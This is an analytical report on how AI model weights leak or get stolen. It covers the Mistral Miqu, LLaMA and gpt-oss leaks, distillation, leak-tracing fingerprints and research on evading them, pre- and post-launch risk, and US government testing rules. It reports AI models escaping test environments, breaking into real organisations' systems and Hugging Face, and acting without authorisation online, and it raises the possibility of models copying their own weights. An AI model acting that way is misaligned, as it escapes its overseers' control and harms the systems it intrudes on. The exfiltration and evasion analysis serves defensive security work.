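In distillation, an imitator trains a new model on the original's answers. If the new model behaves much the same, the imitator may not care about the original's weights. The new model has different weights and may have a different design, so *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) lists distillation and parameter recovery as different methods. The imitator needs its own starting model and chips, and the new model learns only from answers to the questions the imitator asked.

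Distillation doesn't need much bandwidth. In a hypothetical case, 10 million answers of 4,000 bytes each would come to 40 gigabytes, or 4 percent of the size of the one-terabyte model. A single session at 400 bytes a second would need about three years to collect them, but 1,000 sessions would need little more than a day. The limits that make it slow to smuggle out weights do little to stop distillation, and a developer can't set them much lower without making the model useless to its customers.

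Researchers disagree about how good the copy is. Zhou and colleagues think the threat to frontier models is limited, citing a finding by Gudibande and others that imitation picks up mostly style and rarely factual knowledge or ability. Carlini's group wrote in 2024 that copying a model had generally been no cheaper than training one's own.

There is good reason to doubt that this still holds, because Gudibande's experiments date from 2023 and used ordinary chatbot answers. Newer models write out long chains of reasoning, and a student model can learn much more from these. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained several much smaller models on about 800,000 samples produced with the help of its R1 model, and that they became far better at mathematics. DeepSeek was copying its own model and could see all of its reasoning. An outsider has less to work with if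 the service hides or summarises the reasoning, which is one reason for developers to hide it and to think about which testers get the raw version.

Besides US security agencies' accusation against six China-based firms, the White House in July 2026 accused one Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of large-scale theft from US companies in building its open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta warning about dangers* identifies Anthropic as a victim.

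Meanwhile, American companies worried about what the government might do next. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and others signed an open letter warning against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. The letter was about policy and doesn't settle whether Moonshot copied anything.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company trained its model on answers it collected from Claude. The developer's logs can show that a group of accounts asked millions of suspicious questions, but only the accused company knows for certain what it trained on. Anyone can download an open-weight model and notice that it sounds like Claude, but the resemblance is weak evidence because the web is full of text written by Claude, and a company can collect that text without opening an account.

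## What happens when a copy of the weights is handed over?

In January 2024, an employee of an early-access customer of Mistral, an AI company in Paris, put a copy of a Mistral model on the internet. The model had 70 billion parameters, or weights. This is the clearest public case of a partner leaking weights, because Mistral's chief executive confirmed it within days.

### The Mistral leak

On or about 28 January, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files on Hugging Face as miqu-1-70b. The same day, someone linked to them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who tried the model were impressed and began to guess where it came from. One early clue, VentureBeat reported, was that the model expected prompts in the same format as Mistral's models. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". Others suspected that Mistral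 had leaked the model on purpose, since it often released models with little publicity.

On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model.

Quantising a model means storing each weight in fewer bits, which loses some accuracy. At 16 bits per weight, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes. At 4 bits they take up 35 gigabytes, which someone with a 100-megabit connection could upload in about 47 minutes. Mensch didn't say whether Mistral quantised the model before delivering it or the employee did it afterwards. If Mistral did it, perhaps to help customers run the model on cheaper hardware, it also made the model easier to leak. Another user soon converted the weights back to an unquantised format and posted them. The conversion doesn't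 restore the lost accuracy, but it makes further training easier, and Labonne thought that retrained versions might soon beat GPT-4.

According to Mensch, Mistral retrained the model from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, as soon as it had its whole computing cluster, so that it could quickly start working with "a few selected customers". Training finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, in September 2023, so customers could have had the finished version for at most four months before it leaked. Mensch also wrote that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", which is hard to reconcile with a few selected customers unless he meant that nobody had guarded it very closely. He didn't explain why these customers needed the files instead of a hosted service.

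The model may have been old, but The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, in most early community tests and beat the stronger Mistral Medium in some. Even so, Mistral seemed to have no plans to get the files removed. Mensch suggested in a comment on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution".

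He never explained how Mistral had identified the source. The watermark is the obvious possibility. It could show which customer had leaked the model if each customer's copy carried a different one, but otherwise it could show only that the model was Mistral's. Identifying the employee would have taken the customer's access logs or a confession, unless each employee had a separately watermarked copy. With so few customers, Mistral could also have found out by asking them.

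So the watermark may well have helped to find the leaker, but this isn't clear. It didn't stop the leak, and it's also unclear whether it could have deterred the employee, who may not have known it was there.

### LLaMA, and two models on the eve of release

A Meta model had leaked in a similar way a year earlier. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights for non-commercial research to academics, officials and others it approved case by case. About a week later, on 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. LLaMA came in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, it was now the most powerful language model the public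 could download.

Meta didn't deny the leak. A spokesperson said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the decision to share the model with researchers. Nobody has publicly established who the leaker was. Analytics India Magazine claimed that Meta had put a personal identifier in the files to trace leaks, that the leaker had left it in, and that Meta had taken no visible action. No other account confirms this, so the claim is weak evidence that Meta marked the copies.

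Three months later, in a U.S. Senate (2023) letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put the word "leak" in quotation marks. They thought Meta should have known the model would spread, given how little protected it. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered a hosted interface or a restricted environment of its own instead of handing over the weights. The number of researchers matters because each one adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose each recipient independently has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the model (an invented figure). With 10 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 1 percent. With 1,000, it is about 63 percent.

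The senators' evidence of harm was fairly mild. People had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate Tinder conversations. LLaMA also wrote a note pretending to be from someone's son and begging for money, a request ChatGPT refused. The senators expected spammers and criminals to use LLaMA too. A leak of a model that can find and exploit serious software flaws would be much worse, but the LLaMA case is little guide to how much worse.

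Another Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, may have leaked just before its release, but the evidence is too weak to count it. The GenAI360 newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that almost 820 gigabytes had leaked through a Hugging Face repository and reached 4chan. Longport, a financial site, traced the leak to a Microsoft page on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it also mentioned a leak of the model's test scores and may have confused the two. The reported size is plausible, since 405 billion weights at 16 bits each take up 810 gigabytes. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives the official release date as 23 July 2024. If the leak was real, the people who downloaded the model had it about a day before everyone else.

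The gpt-oss leak is better documented, but it mostly exposed information about the models. In the days before OpenAI launched these open-weight models on 5 August 2025, developers noticed Hugging Face repositories with names such as "gpt-oss-120b". The repositories soon disappeared. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* reported that OpenAI staff belonged to the accounts involved, and that a configuration file had leaked. The file described a model with 128 "experts" (specialised parts of the network), four of which process each token.

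OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) later confirmed those numbers. A sample prompt on the launch page mentions that details of the model had leaked in the previous couple of days. A configuration file reveals only the architecture. There is no good evidence that anyone outside obtained the weights early, or that a partner was responsible for the leak.

| Case | Who had the model first | How it got out | How quickly | What the developer lost |
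|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Researchers and others approved by Meta | A torrent posted on 4chan | About a week after the announcement | Control of the weights |
| Mistral's "Miqu", January 2024 | A few early-access customers | A customer's employee posted the files | At most four months after training ended | Control of a compressed copy |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Not clear; the accounts included OpenAI staff | Repositories visible before launch | A few days before launch | Design details |

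No comparable case involving a closed frontier model has come to light in 2025 or 2026. The leaks reported in that period were of other kinds. In March 2026, for example, Fortune (2026) reported that a data leak at Anthropic had exposed a draft announcement of an unreleased model, with headings and a publication date. In the draft, Anthropic warned about the model's cybersecurity risks and set out a cautious rollout, starting with a small group of early-access users.

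### Why nobody could recall the copies

Meta tried to get LLaMA taken down and Mistral did not try to remove its model, but both models stayed available. Meta's copyright requests took at least one repository offline, but a torrent has no central store of files to shut down. People who have downloaded the model send pieces of it directly to others, so it stays available as long as anyone with a full copy is connected.

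Attempts to take a model down can also prompt people to make more copies. When a user asked Hugging Face to remove Mistral's model, in a thread called *Ethical issue(s)*, one person replied that they were putting it on a torrent and another promised to upload it again if it disappeared. Most of this was probably bravado, but one person following through would be enough to keep the model available. Even if a developer persuaded 99 percent of 10,000 downloaders to delete a model, 100 people would still have copies, and any of them could upload it again.

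People can also retrain a leaked model or merge it with another, creating a new file that a search for exact copies would miss. Within days of the Mistral leak, people were sharing the unquantised version as well as the original files.

A takedown can still have some effect, because respectable companies don't want to build products on a model they have no licence to use. But it mostly restrains the people the developer had least reason to fear. After the LLaMA leak, Stanford researchers made a variant called Alpaca but held back its weights while they talked to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* noted the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for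 it.

Unlike Anthropic, which hosted the Mythos Preview model that outsiders got into in April 2026, Meta and Mistral had nothing to switch off.

### Marking each recipient's copy

A developer that has to deliver copies of the weights can make each one slightly different. If a leaked copy turns up, the developer can tell from the differences whose it was. Researchers call these differences watermarks or fingerprints, but don't use the terms consistently.

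*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to trace a leaked copy to its recipient. Before delivery, the developer trains each recipient's copy to give particular answers to a different set of secret prompts. If a suspicious model appears online, the developer sends it the secret prompts and checks whether the answers match any recipient's set. The developer needs to be able to query the model but doesn't need to see its weights.

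The team chooses answers that are sensible but uncommon, because an unrelated model may give ordinary answers by chance, and learning answers that are too strange damages the model. For each prompt, they rank the model's possible next tokens by probability, set aside the most likely ones that together make up 80 percent of the probability, and pick at random from the next three. For the prompt "On a cold evening I like to eat", most models might continue with "soup" or "stew", and the secret answer might be "porridge".

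One match proves very little, so the developer needs many. Suppose it has M secret prompts, picks each answer from k candidates, and claims the model if more than m answers match. The paper shows that the chance of wrongly claiming an unrelated model is no higher than:

- exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

The team's experiments used k = 3. With that value and a rule that more than 60 percent of the answers must match, the chance of a false claim is guaranteed to be below about 24 percent with 10 prompts and below one in a million with 100. These are worst-case limits, and the real chances should be much lower, but they show why a handful of prompts isn't enough to accuse a customer.

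Each check may also use up its prompts, because whoever runs the suspicious model could notice and block them. Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into a model with 8 billion parameters without making it noticeably worse, enough for about 245 checks at 100 fingerprints each. The fingerprints survived a round of ordinary further training better than earlier designs.

Marks are harder to detect when a thief is trying to hide them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten fingerprinting methods against someone who holds the weights and runs a public service with them. They found ways to evade all ten, mostly with complete success, while keeping the model useful to customers. Most earlier tests covered only accidental damage, such as further training for an unrelated purpose. *EverTracer* (2025), which proposes another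 method, says researchers have hardly studied deliberate attempts to erase what a marked model has memorised. The method also needs token probabilities, which a thief has no reason to provide.

Two customers with differently marked copies might also combine them to blur both marks. *BlackCATT* (2026) studied this in federated learning, where several parties train a model together and each holds a copy during training. It found that simple marks on each copy were not enough to identify the culprits. It also raised the possibility that a participant might leak an earlier version, which would be less useful but also less well marked. A developer that hands out checkpoints during training could face the same problem. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tries to mark copies of image generators so that any combination of them stops working. That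 makes it harder for a group of leakers to hide, but one recipient can still leak an intact copy.

*BlackCATT* and the image-model work both study settings that differ from delivering a large language model to a customer, so their results may not carry over exactly, but the general difficulty does. *ZK-Trace* (2026) treats three abilities as separate: proving who owns a model, identifying which recipient leaked it, and surviving later changes to the weights. A developer that says its copies are watermarked may only be able to prove ownership.

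Even a perfect watermark helps only after a leak, and only if the developer can test the leaked copy, which it can't do if a thief runs the model privately. Watermarks might still deter some leaks if recipients know about them and expect consequences if they are caught. The two known cases give them little reason to expect any. Mistral's chief executive joked about the leak, and Meta took no public action against whoever leaked LLaMA, if it knew who that was. A contract that names a penalty, together with access logs that connect each copy to a person, would probably deter a careless employee more than a better watermark would.

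### How far to trust such a short list

Two confirmed leaks of weights and one of design details are not enough to estimate how often partners leak. Nobody has published how many copies developers have delivered, and deliveries that go well don't make the news. Before launching gpt-oss, OpenAI worked with more than a dozen hosting and software partners, along with chipmakers and early customers, some of whom explored running the models on their own premises. Many of them presumably had the weights early. If so, most or all of them didn't leak them.

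The cases also involve developers that were relatively relaxed about protecting their weights. Meta's policy was to share LLaMA with outside researchers. Mistral had built its model on published weights and, by its own account, hadn't been very careful with it. OpenAI was about to release the gpt-oss weights publicly. Developers hand over weights more readily when losing them wouldn't do much harm, and people who leak such models may feel that they are only speeding up their release. A partner holding a closed model worth hundreds of millions of dollars would hopefully take more care, but it would also attract much more capable thieves.

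Weights can leak without a sophisticated attack. In the Mistral case, someone with legitimate access uploaded some files, so better defences against hackers at Mistral's own offices would not have prevented the leak. LLaMA was probably also leaked by someone with legitimate access.

The lack of public cases involving closed frontier models has at least three possible explanations. Developers rarely give those weights to outsiders, which probably explains much of it. The few organisations that hold copies may also guard them well, or someone may have stolen a model and kept quiet. Both confirmed leaks became known because the leakers wanted an audience and posted the files where thousands of people would see them. A government or rival company that stole weights would want to keep the theft secret, and the developer itself might not know about it. The public record is therefore a decent guide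 to careless or idealistic leakers, but we can learn almost nothing from it about spies.

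## Is a model more likely to leak before launch than after it?

The answer depends mostly on whether anyone outside the developer holds a copy of the weights. If partners have copies, a month before launch is probably riskier than a month after it, because the weights can be stolen from more places. If outsiders have only hosted access, they add little risk of weight theft, though they create a risk of unauthorised use. A model usually spends much longer in public use than in testing, so the total risk of theft may be higher after launch even when the monthly risk is lower.

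No published data can show whether a model is more likely to leak before launch or after it. There are no confirmed thefts of weights, so researchers have no rates to compare. The arguments on each side are based on a few leaks, some related security failures and, in places, reasoning alone.

### Why the weeks before launch might be riskier

Before launch, a developer gives new organisations access to its model. David Lindner, the security chief who thought a Mythos Preview leak was inevitable, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that every organisation Anthropic added made a leak more likely. According to PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of AI risks, finding the leaker also gets harder as more people gain access. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that each new partner or cloud connection gives hackers another way in, and that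 hackers turn to easier targets as others become better defended. It cites Silk Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has used compromised cloud accounts and stolen API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach online services) to collect sensitive data. CSIS gives no example involving model weights.

The Mistral leak supports the point about numbers, since a customer's employee posted the files. There is no comparable evidence that adding partners quickly causes leaks. Mistral had only a few early customers, and they may have had the model for months. The group that got into Mythos Preview did so on the day it was announced, which might suggest hurried preparation, but they reportedly got in through a contractor rather than one of the new partners.

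Evaluators often build a testing environment for a single job, so it may get less checking than a service that runs for years. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from within or around an outside partner's testing environment and then broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The same partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

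Nothing in Anthropic's accounts suggests that any weights leaked, but keeping a copy on a machine that everyone wrongly believes is offline would be very risky. The incidents are decent evidence that testing environments can get too little checking. They don't show that permanent services are checked any better, and the problem may lie with the one partner that built all four tests.

The Claude models in these incidents were also running without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at UK AISI, in which Claude Mythos 5, again without cyber safeguards, took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In that case, UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also running with fewer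 refusals and without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking, according to ThreatDown, a security company's site. DW, the German broadcaster, quoted OpenAI as calling one of them "an even more capable pre-release model".

So reduced-safeguard variants can do damage before launch, but no public case offers evidence on whether people are more likely to leak them. Developers also keep using such variants after launch. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol, another model in the Hugging Face incident, was already on the market.

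A model that can break out of a test might also be able to copy its own weights to the outside. The Metaculus forecasting question *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* is about whether the Hugging Face incident involved such copying. The 14 people who had answered by September 2026 put the chance of confirmation at 7 percent.

Tight deadlines could plausibly make a leak before launch more likely, though no known case supports this. An evaluator with less than a week to test a model probably won't spend two days reviewing its own security, and a developer in a hurry to launch may approve accounts it would otherwise question. But a short testing period also gives a thief less time. Testing during training, which OpenAI began to offer in late 2026, leaves testers less rushed but adds several months in which the model could leak.

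Unreleased models attract people who want an early look. The group that got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview tried several methods before one worked, according to Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026). General launch removes most of this motive because curious people can sign up, so this kind of unauthorised use is largely a pre-launch problem.

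Governments have a longer-lasting motive. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, argues that Chinese spies most want models still in development or testing, because these are ahead of anything on the market. CSIS also calls unreleased weights high-value targets. But launching a closed model doesn't give a foreign government the weights, so a government that wanted them before launch will still want them afterward. Neither piece describes an attempt to steal a particular unreleased model.

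Demand for a model probably affects whether it leaks. In May 2022, Meta began sharing OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, with researchers who applied for it. Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) asked whether the weights would become public through a leak or hack by the start of 2023, and they didn't. LLaMA, which Meta shared on similar terms a year later, leaked in about a week. Size may explain some of the difference. At 16 bits per weight, OPT-175B takes up 350 gigabytes, while the smallest version of LLaMA takes up 14, small enough that hobbyists could hope to run it at home.

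Inside knowledge is the mechanism with the best evidence, because the group that used Mythos Preview reportedly relied on it. But it helped them use the model, and no one has suggested it would have helped them copy the weights.

*AI Security Priorities* warns that foreign governments are recruiting insiders at American AI companies and using deception to get people into remote jobs. It also cites a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. These efforts presumably continue whether or not a launch is near.

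### Why they might be safer

Few outsiders normally have access before launch compared with the developer's own staff. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading American AI company could interact with model weights in their daily research. Dean also assumed that roughly 0.5 percent of employees with access to important secrets were leaking them to the other side, a rate based loosely on spies in the Manhattan Project. If that rate applied to everyone who works with the weights, about five of those 1,000 employees would be leaking secrets, and a partner's team of 20 would have a slightly less than 10 percent chance of including at least one person who was.

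These are guesses, but the developer's insiders are clearly a risk both before and after launch. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says even leading developers admit they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of frontier companies at roughly SL3, which isn't meant to stop states. *The Hidden AI Frontier* says a model spends months in internal use before release, so the risk begins before any outsider gets access.

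A few evaluators with hosted access add little to the risk of a leak. A large early-access scheme may add more. If Lindner was right that thousands of people could use Mythos Preview, access to it was not limited to a few people.

A small group of users also receives less data, so a thief has less traffic in which to hide stolen weights. Public services often move hundreds of gigabytes a day, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. If a public service sends out 500 gigabytes a day and a thief can use all of it to hide weights in the answers, stealing a terabyte of weights would take two days. With a few testers who receive only 1 gigabyte a day between them, the same theft would take nearly three years, and the model might not be worth having by then.

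Low traffic should make problems easier to spot, but only if someone is monitoring it. The Mythos Preview group still had access after two weeks. Anthropic didn't find the January testing incident until August. Its initial search for such cases, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, so such incidents appear to be rare. But the delay suggests that a small, closed test can go wrong for months without anyone noticing.

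After launch, the weights are on many more machines, often in several regions and sometimes with more than one cloud company. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes an extreme case in which a thief controls 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can send in 8 seconds, too fast for any security team to react. A model in limited testing is unlikely to run on 10,000 servers, so this thief would probably have to wait for launch.

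The risk doesn't grow in proportion to the number of servers, though. If one administrator's login opens all of them, adding more hardly raises the risk. Some of the servers also receive the model before launch, because cloud companies have to load it in advance. There is no public case of anyone stealing a closed model's weights from a public service, so the arguments about traffic and servers both rest on reasoning rather than known incidents.

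### A worked comparison

Some invented numbers show how the monthly risk can be higher before launch while the total is higher after it. Suppose that thieves have a 0.1 percent chance each month of stealing the weights from the developer's own systems, and a 0.5 percent chance of stealing them from each of three partners with delivered copies. After one month the model launches and the partners delete their copies. The public service then runs for a year, with a 0.2 percent chance of theft each month. If all these risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

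- before launch: 1 − (0.999 × 0.995³), or about 1.6 percent
- in the year after launch: 1 − 0.998¹², or about 2.4 percent

The month before launch is about eight times as risky as any single month after it, but the year after launch is riskier overall. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results:

| Change | Risk before launch | Risk in the year after launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 2.4% |
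| Partners get hosted access instead of copies | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Partners hold copies for four months before launch | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Partners keep their copies for a year after launch | 1.6% | 18.5% |

Hosted access removes the extra risk from the partners' copies but leaves the developer's own 0.1 percent risk. If the partners hold copies, a pre-launch period longer than about six weeks carries more total risk than the period after launch.

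Whether partners keep their copies after launch makes the biggest difference. If a developer shares weights for a month of testing before launch and never makes sure that its partners delete them, those copies could still be stolen long after the model launches.

The calculation assumes that thefts are independent across places and months. They probably aren't entirely independent, since three partners might all rely on the same faulty software, as thousands of companies did in the attack that reached Mercor. If the three copies always leaked together or not at all, the risk before launch would be about 0.6 percent instead of 1.6 percent. That would still be three times the risk of a month of serving the model to the public.

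Forecasts offer only a rough check on the invented rates. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* included a question on whether anyone would steal or leak a frontier developer's weights before 2030. The median forecast was 65 percent. If the risk is constant over those five years, that is about 1.7 percent a month for the whole industry, or 0.17 percent per company if ten companies share the risk equally. This is close to the invented rate for public service, but only six people had made a forecast.

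In May 2026, Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of*, a small play-money market, gave a 41 percent chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a theft of weights in a cyberattack before 2027. That is nearly 2 percent a month for each company, about ten times the rate from Metaculus. The market covers only thefts that a company announces, and one trader, who thought 25 percent was a better estimate, noted that companies have every incentive not to disclose them. Dean modelled a scenario that includes a successful Chinese theft in early 2027. None of these forecasts separates the period before launch from the one after, so they can't show which is riskier.

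### How much would a leak cost?

A leak just before an open release does little harm. Someone who took the gpt-oss weights a few days early would have gained a few days' use of files that OpenAI was about to give away. OpenAI would have lost the surprise and any chance to delay the release over a last-minute safety problem.

Losing a closed model would be far more serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves wouldn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to deploy models safely. The Cipher Brief adds that a rival could distill a stolen model's abilities into smaller, cheaper models, which would help it get around American limits on chip exports.

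Reduced safeguards matter less if a model's weights leak than if someone uses a hosted model without authorisation, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards anyway. Intruders using an ordinary hosted model still have to get past its refusals and filters, whereas a reduced-safeguard variant may answer their requests.

The timing of a leak matters most for a model that can find security flaws, because early access gives defenders a head start. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. An attacker with the same model during those weeks might have found some of them first. By the general launch, at least those flaws would be useless to attackers.

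A stolen model also loses value as other developers catch up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. Suppose, very crudely, that the loss from a theft falls steadily from its full amount at launch to nothing a year later. The average theft during that year would then do half as much damage as one before launch, so the 2.4 percent risk would mean an expected loss of about 1.2 percent of the full amount. For the month before launch, with three delivered copies, the expected loss is 1.6 percent, which is more than for the whole year of public service. If the partners had only hosted access, the expected loss for that month would be 0.1 percent, much less than for the year after launch.

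## What security terms apply when governments test unreleased models?

Government testers are the outsiders most likely to need their own copy of the weights. Some work on classified networks, which normally have no connection to the internet, so they can't log in to the developer's servers. An executive order from June 2026 lists the kinds of protection that US agencies should give an unreleased model, but the White House has kept the detailed terms private.

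### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI tests models under agreements with the companies that make them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements gave CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

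Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed with their own agreements on 5 May 2026. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says the parties had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the administration's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's directives. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). Neither account gives the new wording. Such memoranda are often less binding than contracts, so it is unclear what a developer could claim if the government leaked its model.

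By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced safeguards. NIST says evaluators from across government may take part, so staff from several agencies may use a model before launch.

The agreements also "support testing in classified environments", which raises the question of where the weights sit. NIST's announcement gives no answer, and neither does the executive order that followed it. There are at least three possibilities:

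- The developer delivers a copy to machines that a government agency runs.
- A cloud company hosts the model in a data centre that it operates for classified work.
- The developer keeps the weights, and testers send questions from a secure room over an ordinary connection.

Keeping the model on the developer's servers protects the weights best, but testers couldn't safely ask it classified questions, because those servers would receive them. An agency that wants to ask about a secret weapon design or an undisclosed software flaw probably needs a model running somewhere it trusts.

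CSIS reports that Los Alamos, a government laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, runs OpenAI's closed reasoning models on its own supercomputer, Venado. The weights are presumably on Venado. This suggests that OpenAI will put weights on a government machine under some conditions, but it isn't evidence about testing before launch, because Los Alamos uses the models for research.

### Executive Order 14409

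President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Much of it is about defending computer systems against AI-assisted hacking. Section 3 of the text, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme for testing unreleased models. It gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps to protect the government's most sensitive networks. The scheme works roughly like this:

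1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking abilities and a classified threshold.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to have early access after that.

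The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe the period as a review before release, as if the model then goes on sale. If those partners use the model for four weeks before general launch, the government could have had access for almost two months by then. The order sets no limit on how long the trusted-partner stage can last.

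Government access is subject to "appropriate" requirements of several kinds, which the order names but doesn't define. To protect a set of weights, officials and developers would have to turn each one into something specific:

| Requirement in the order | What it would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Who in government may know about the model and its abilities |
| Cybersecurity | Which networks may hold or reach the model, and what attackers they must withstand |
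| Insider risk | How many staff get access, and how agencies vet and monitor them |
| Intellectual property | Whether officials may study or copy the model's design |
| Use | Whether an agency may use the model for its own work as well as test it |
| Nondisclosure | What testers may tell other agencies, contractors and allies |

The order sets no minimum standard for any of these, such as a level on RAND's scale. It also has no rule about deleting a copy when the 30 days end, which would be a serious gap if agencies received weights.

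Limits on use may be the hardest terms to agree on. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a separate memorandum on national security uses of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". An agency that tests a model may therefore also want to use it, and so have a reason to keep its copy. A separate contract for continued use could address this. The memorandum also directs the NSA and others to help industry secure its data centres, so the government provides security advice as well as being a possible source of leaks.

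### How voluntary is the testing?

Section 3 expressly rules out using its provisions to require a licence, preclearance or permit for new models. On paper, a developer can therefore decline to take part, or offer hosted access but refuse to deliver the weights.

Refusal looked harder after events in the same month. On 12 June Anthropic received the government order that led it to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to a limited rollout of its next model. Altman reportedly told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" but that OpenAI would work with the government. By July, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the administration was dictating which companies could use new models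 from both developers.

None of these reports describes a government demanding a model's weights. But a developer that needs the government's goodwill to launch its next model might find it awkward to refuse.

The Congressional Research Service has the opposite worry, that major developers might decline to take part, or that the government might define covered models too narrowly or have too little time to find the risks. Both concerns could be justified, since the companies most exposed to government pressure are also the ones already cooperating.

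### The framework that the White House didn't publish

The order gave agencies 60 days to write the detailed framework. On 3 August the White House announced that they had met the deadline but wouldn't describe the contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August, officials went through the finished version with staff from invited companies, and reporters soon learned some of its terms.

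The fullest account is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which cites several people briefed on the meetings. During the 30-day review, the government would limit employees' access to the models. The models would be "stored in high-security environments", with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from various parts of the administration would take part in the review, so more than one office could have access.

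A covered model would have to be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the people briefed said that the framework didn't clearly define the last two. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports that open models are excluded, citing three people familiar with the policy. The exclusion does little to weaken leak prevention, because the developer of an open model intends to publish the weights anyway. It could do more harm to cybersecurity, since nobody can withdraw an open model after discovering that it is good at hacking.

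Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. This should mean fewer versions to protect and less time between testing and launch. But a government that tests only the nearly finished model will miss problems that arise during training, such as when OpenAI's models escaped and got into Hugging Face's systems.

### What "stored" would mean

The word "stored" is the best public clue that the government might hold weights. A tester who uses a hosted service can store only questions and answers. If agencies store the models themselves, they have copies of the weights, and the developer has to trust them to delete those copies.

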